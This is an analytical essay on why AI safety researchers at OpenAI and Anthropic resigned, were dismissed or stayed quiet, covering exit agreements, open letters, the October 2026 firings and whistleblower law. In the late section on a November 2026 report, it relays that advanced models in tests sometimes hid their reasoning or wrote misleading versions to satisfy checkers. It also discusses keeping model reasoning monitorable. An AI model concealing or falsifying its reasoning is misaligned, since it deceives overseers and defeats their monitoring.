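Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first. He thought they have another reason to stay when leaving doesn't free them from the consequences. A researcher who resigns because AI might kill everyone still faces that risk, and may fear that the company will behave worse without them. People in that position who leave often keep arguing from outside, as Brundage and Coxon did.

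Hirschman was also wary of critics who stay. He discussed the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. An administration can recognise such a person as its house dissenter. This makes the dissenter feel better, but everybody expects the objections and therefore discounts them, and the policy continues.

There are at least five possible explanations for the pattern at OpenAI:

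1. Staff had no agreed test to point to, so resigning was the only way to register a negative judgement.
2. They objected inside the company first and left when that failed.
3. Contracts and the risk of dismissal made criticism too expensive.
4. They could have spoken from inside, but expected people to believe a resignation more readily.
5. Colleagues who stayed had reached the same conclusions, and outsiders never heard them.

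Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things. For example, if objections failed, there should be some trace of them. If fear kept staff quiet, they should have been more willing to speak anonymously or in large groups.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. Such equity can make up most of an employee's wealth at a fast-growing start-up.

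Kokotajlo was the best-known person to refuse. The New York Times later reported that his units were worth about $1.7 million, the great majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose them all.

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it. Four days later Vox published documents that made his account harder to accept. Altman had signed papers for the company that held the staff's equity, and these gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or keep their holders out of the share sales it organised. Those sales were the main way to turn units into money, because the units had no public market. OpenAI had also given some people only seven days to sign their exit papers. Altman's signature doesn't prove that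 he knew, since chief executives sign many documents without studying every clause.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise had been mutual.

These agreements applied to people who left, so on their own they would have made former staff quieter than current staff. They don't explain why the criticism came from former staff, but they do help explain why people who left before late May 2024, when OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, said so little. Saunders declined to explain his resignation in February and began to speak that summer, after the release, though other things may have changed his mind. The agreements are also a reason to discount friendly farewells from that period. Sutskever's came nine days before the release, and it isn't publicly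 known whether he had signed.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, raised an objection with the board while he still worked at OpenAI. In April 2023 a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system and stole information, and OpenAI kept the breach private. Aschenbrenner later wrote the directors a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop industrial spies from China and elsewhere. He says the memo caused tension between the board and management, and that human resources gave him a warning.

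OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, the leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, and the company told him explicitly that an earlier memo he had written about security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI says the memo had nothing to do with it. His version became public in June 2024, when Zvi's *OpenAI #8* covered it together with the exit agreements and an open letter from staff.

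The two sides agree about the memo and the dismissal but not about whether they were connected. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the memo and the company's records. Saunders's Senate testimony about weak access controls lends some support to the memo, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI dismissed the man who wrote it. Colleagues didn't need to know the reason to become more careful, because they could see that someone who had gone over management's head to the board had lost his job about a month before the agreements came to light.

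### The Right to Warn letter and the securities complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Five former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, signed by name, as did one current and one former researcher at Google DeepMind. The other six, four of them still at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Current staff withheld their names because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

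The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have hardly any duty to share it, and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Until governments supervise the companies, they argued, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* also reports this complaint. The signers added that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and most of what worried the signers was legal.

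They asked the companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise
- a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

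OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable systems.

The four anonymous signers are direct evidence that some people still at OpenAI shared the departing researchers' concerns within three weeks of Leike's thread. But there were only four, and they signed a letter about the right to raise an alarm, which is milder than saying that the company's alignment work was failing.

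In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the commission's rewards for useful tips. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to the commission. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

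### The dismissals of October 2026

By 2026 OpenAI again employed safety researchers who criticised it openly. Before joining the company, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper that Jasmine Wang co-wrote. It argued that developers should preserve AI models' written reasoning because it gives people a rare chance to see how a system reaches its decisions.

All three spoke frankly in public while they worked there. Zvi collected some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

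They also worked through the company's own channels. A Wall Street Journal report, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened:

1. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for the companies to avoid such designs.
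2. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent him a version without company secrets.
3. Meanwhile METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, with Greenblatt helping to analyse the logs. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, and became its main technical contact. He and Greenblatt used OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
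4. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began an investigation into the leak.
5. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed them all, in meetings held at the same time.

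CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried OpenAI's first statement on 1 October. OpenAI and the researchers have since disagreed on almost every detail.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for dismissal | They had been outspoken about safety or had worked with outsiders | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once |
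| Contact with outside groups | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and none of the three shared company secrets | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Disappearing messages | Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Signal wasn't an approved channel, though its use wasn't the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang says she opened one by mistake, reported it, and had asked a year earlier to lose her access | The company had no problem with the access itself |
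| Explanation | They received nothing in writing | It generally keeps employment matters private |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep its researchers in open dialogue with outsiders. They also denied being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

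Balesni was blunter on X, writing that OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", they wrote. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They supported the letter's recommendations, and according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an internal memo had already told staff the same.

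Some facts favour OpenAI. The three had openly criticised the company for some time before it acted, and it had given Korbak a central part in an investigation that was likely to embarrass it. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to guard the design of their models. That autumn, Anthropic promised METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, but it excluded model designs from what its employees should share with them.

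OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone test its account of the dismissals. The three people it dismissed were unusually important critics, central to the call for a slowdown, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the effort to keep models' reasoning readable. Zvi points out that OpenAI would say it supported the letter's requests whether or not it meant to carry them out. He thinks only actions that require a sacrifice from OpenAI could convince staff that criticism is safe. Two former employees he quotes, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, read the dismissals as part of a pattern or a warning to anyone who dissents.

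Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they affected colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that he was hearing from people at OpenAI who were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. The letter therefore asked for written rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would help in either case, because employees who can't tell what is allowed will avoid some things that are.

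Three weeks later a different internal objection came to light. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could be released on time. OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August, had not mentioned the warnings.

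The attack then happened during a test. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said its new monitoring, run on a replay of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. OpenAI built that monitoring after it knew what had happened, so the result doesn't prove that earlier monitoring would have prevented the attack, but it makes the two employees' warning look sound.

### What whistleblower law protects

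When people left in 2024, no law had been written specifically to protect AI employees who reported dangers. California's SB 53, which covers the largest AI models and took effect in January 2026, now bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers, or using contracts to stop them, though the protection depends on whom the employee tells.

| Who hears the concern | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
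| --- | --- |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| The anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide | Yes |
| An outside safety group such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway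 for legitimate reasons.

Most of the statements by people who left would fall outside this law. Coxon trained models, so he probably wouldn't have counted as a covered employee. Leike would have, but his complaint that the company favours products and is slow to hand out chips doesn't describe a specific danger. The law is much better suited to the two employees who warned about monitoring.

The act probably covers the jobs of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. It might protect what they told managers, if a court accepted that those statements concerned a specific danger, but it wouldn't protect what they told Greenblatt. OpenAI's stated ground, mishandling of information, is the kind of independent reason that the company would have to prove.

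European law gives whistleblowers a little more protection. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. It sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when an official report has led to no action. But it applies only to reports of breaches, and few of the people who left alleged one.

Some lawmakers would rather not depend on employees for such information. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited the Hugging Face attack and called for mandatory independent audits. He quoted an OpenAI staffer who told Time that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot" and contrasted this with how related incidents looked from inside.

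### Staff who spoke and stayed

The researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs about three weeks after two senior people at Anthropic made far more alarming statements. As far as is publicly known, the two at Anthropic kept their jobs. Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon's thread on the day he posted it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is a harsher technical verdict than anything in Leike's thread.

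Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, also explained why people carry on despite the danger, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He cited commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible companies are in the race, and said many staff desperately want to slow down. He stays because he hopes his research will make an extinction-level outcome less likely. This is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty, except that Marks doesn't claim to be changing the company's direction.

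Amodei agreed with much of Coxon's thread, so Hubinger and Marks weren't opposing their chief executive. The public replies at Anthropic therefore don't show how the company would treat staff who take the bigger risk of criticising a policy he supports.

A larger group had already called for a slowdown in the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading companies. That would mean a total staff of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, of whom about nine in ten didn't sign. Some of them will have disagreed with the letter, and others will have been busy, cautious or unaware of it.

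Signing the text with more than a thousand others is much safer than writing a memo alone, because no company could dismiss them all. It also makes no claim about any one company's alignment team. Still, people who ask for a slowdown so that safety can catch up must think safety has fallen behind.

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, because researchers had no technical way to control them. In tests, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people checking. Some of the sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training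 new models.

The sources feared that executives would put profit first, and employees at more than one company thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when that was costly, and that a model isn't safe just because the company keeps it internal.

The report is good evidence that such opinions are widespread inside the companies, but weak evidence about the models, since nobody outside can examine them. Some of the sources were not employees. Casar said afterwards that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. It isn't surprising that the employees preferred to speak through a journalist less than two months after the October dismissals.

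### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that people first objected inside the company, without success. Leike had disagreed with the leadership for a long time before he reached a breaking point. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI had repeatedly refused his team's requests for chips. Brundage had told executives and the board where he saw gaps, and Robinson had found it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking. The boldest attempt was the board's removal of Altman in November 2023. Sutskever supported it and lost influence as a result.

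But this evidence is one-sided, because an objection that succeeds rarely leads to a resignation or a news story. For example, OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and paused training in August, and staff may have successfully pushed for both. The accounts of people who left show that internal objections failed in their cases, but not how often such objections fail.

The missing criterion helps to explain why objections raised inside the company failed, but not why the people who left spoke out and others didn't, since neither group had one. When two people disagree about whether safety has enough priority, it is one person's judgement against the other's, and in a company the more senior person wins. A concrete complaint isn't always enough, though. The two employees who warned about monitoring reported a specific fault, and executives still put the schedule first.

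Fear of the consequences is part of the explanation, but a smaller part than the exit agreements suggest. It fits the anonymous signers of June 2024, Axios's sources, and the people who told Fortune about the missing compute, some of whom feared for their jobs and so presumably still had them. It doesn't fit Hubinger, Marks or the named signers of the July letter, and Korbak and Balesni were openly critical at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026. Whether fear keeps people silent seems to depend on how management reacts and how many others are speaking.

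There is little sign that many people resigned in order to be believed. Saunders said nothing for months after leaving, which makes no sense if he resigned to give his words weight. Leike moved to a similar job when he resigned. Coxon fits better, because he had arranged press coverage in advance and urged others to call for different conditions. However, resigning at a personal sacrifice does explain whom the public notices. A letter signed by more than a thousand employees in July drew far less reaction than Coxon's thread in September. Hubinger, who knew much more about alignment than Coxon did, reached a mass audience largely because he replied to him.

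There is good evidence that insiders privately agreed in 2026, but much less for 2024. The technology commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at the companies began to shift in June 2026, as models became more persistent and more capable in internal tests. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that Leike's colleagues felt in May 2024 what Hubinger's colleagues felt two years later. Schulman, who took over the alignment work from Leike, said he had the leadership's support. Four anonymous signatures and half a dozen sources on compute show that Leike wasn't alone, but not that he spoke for most of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety. OpenAI has never published a survey of what those people thought.
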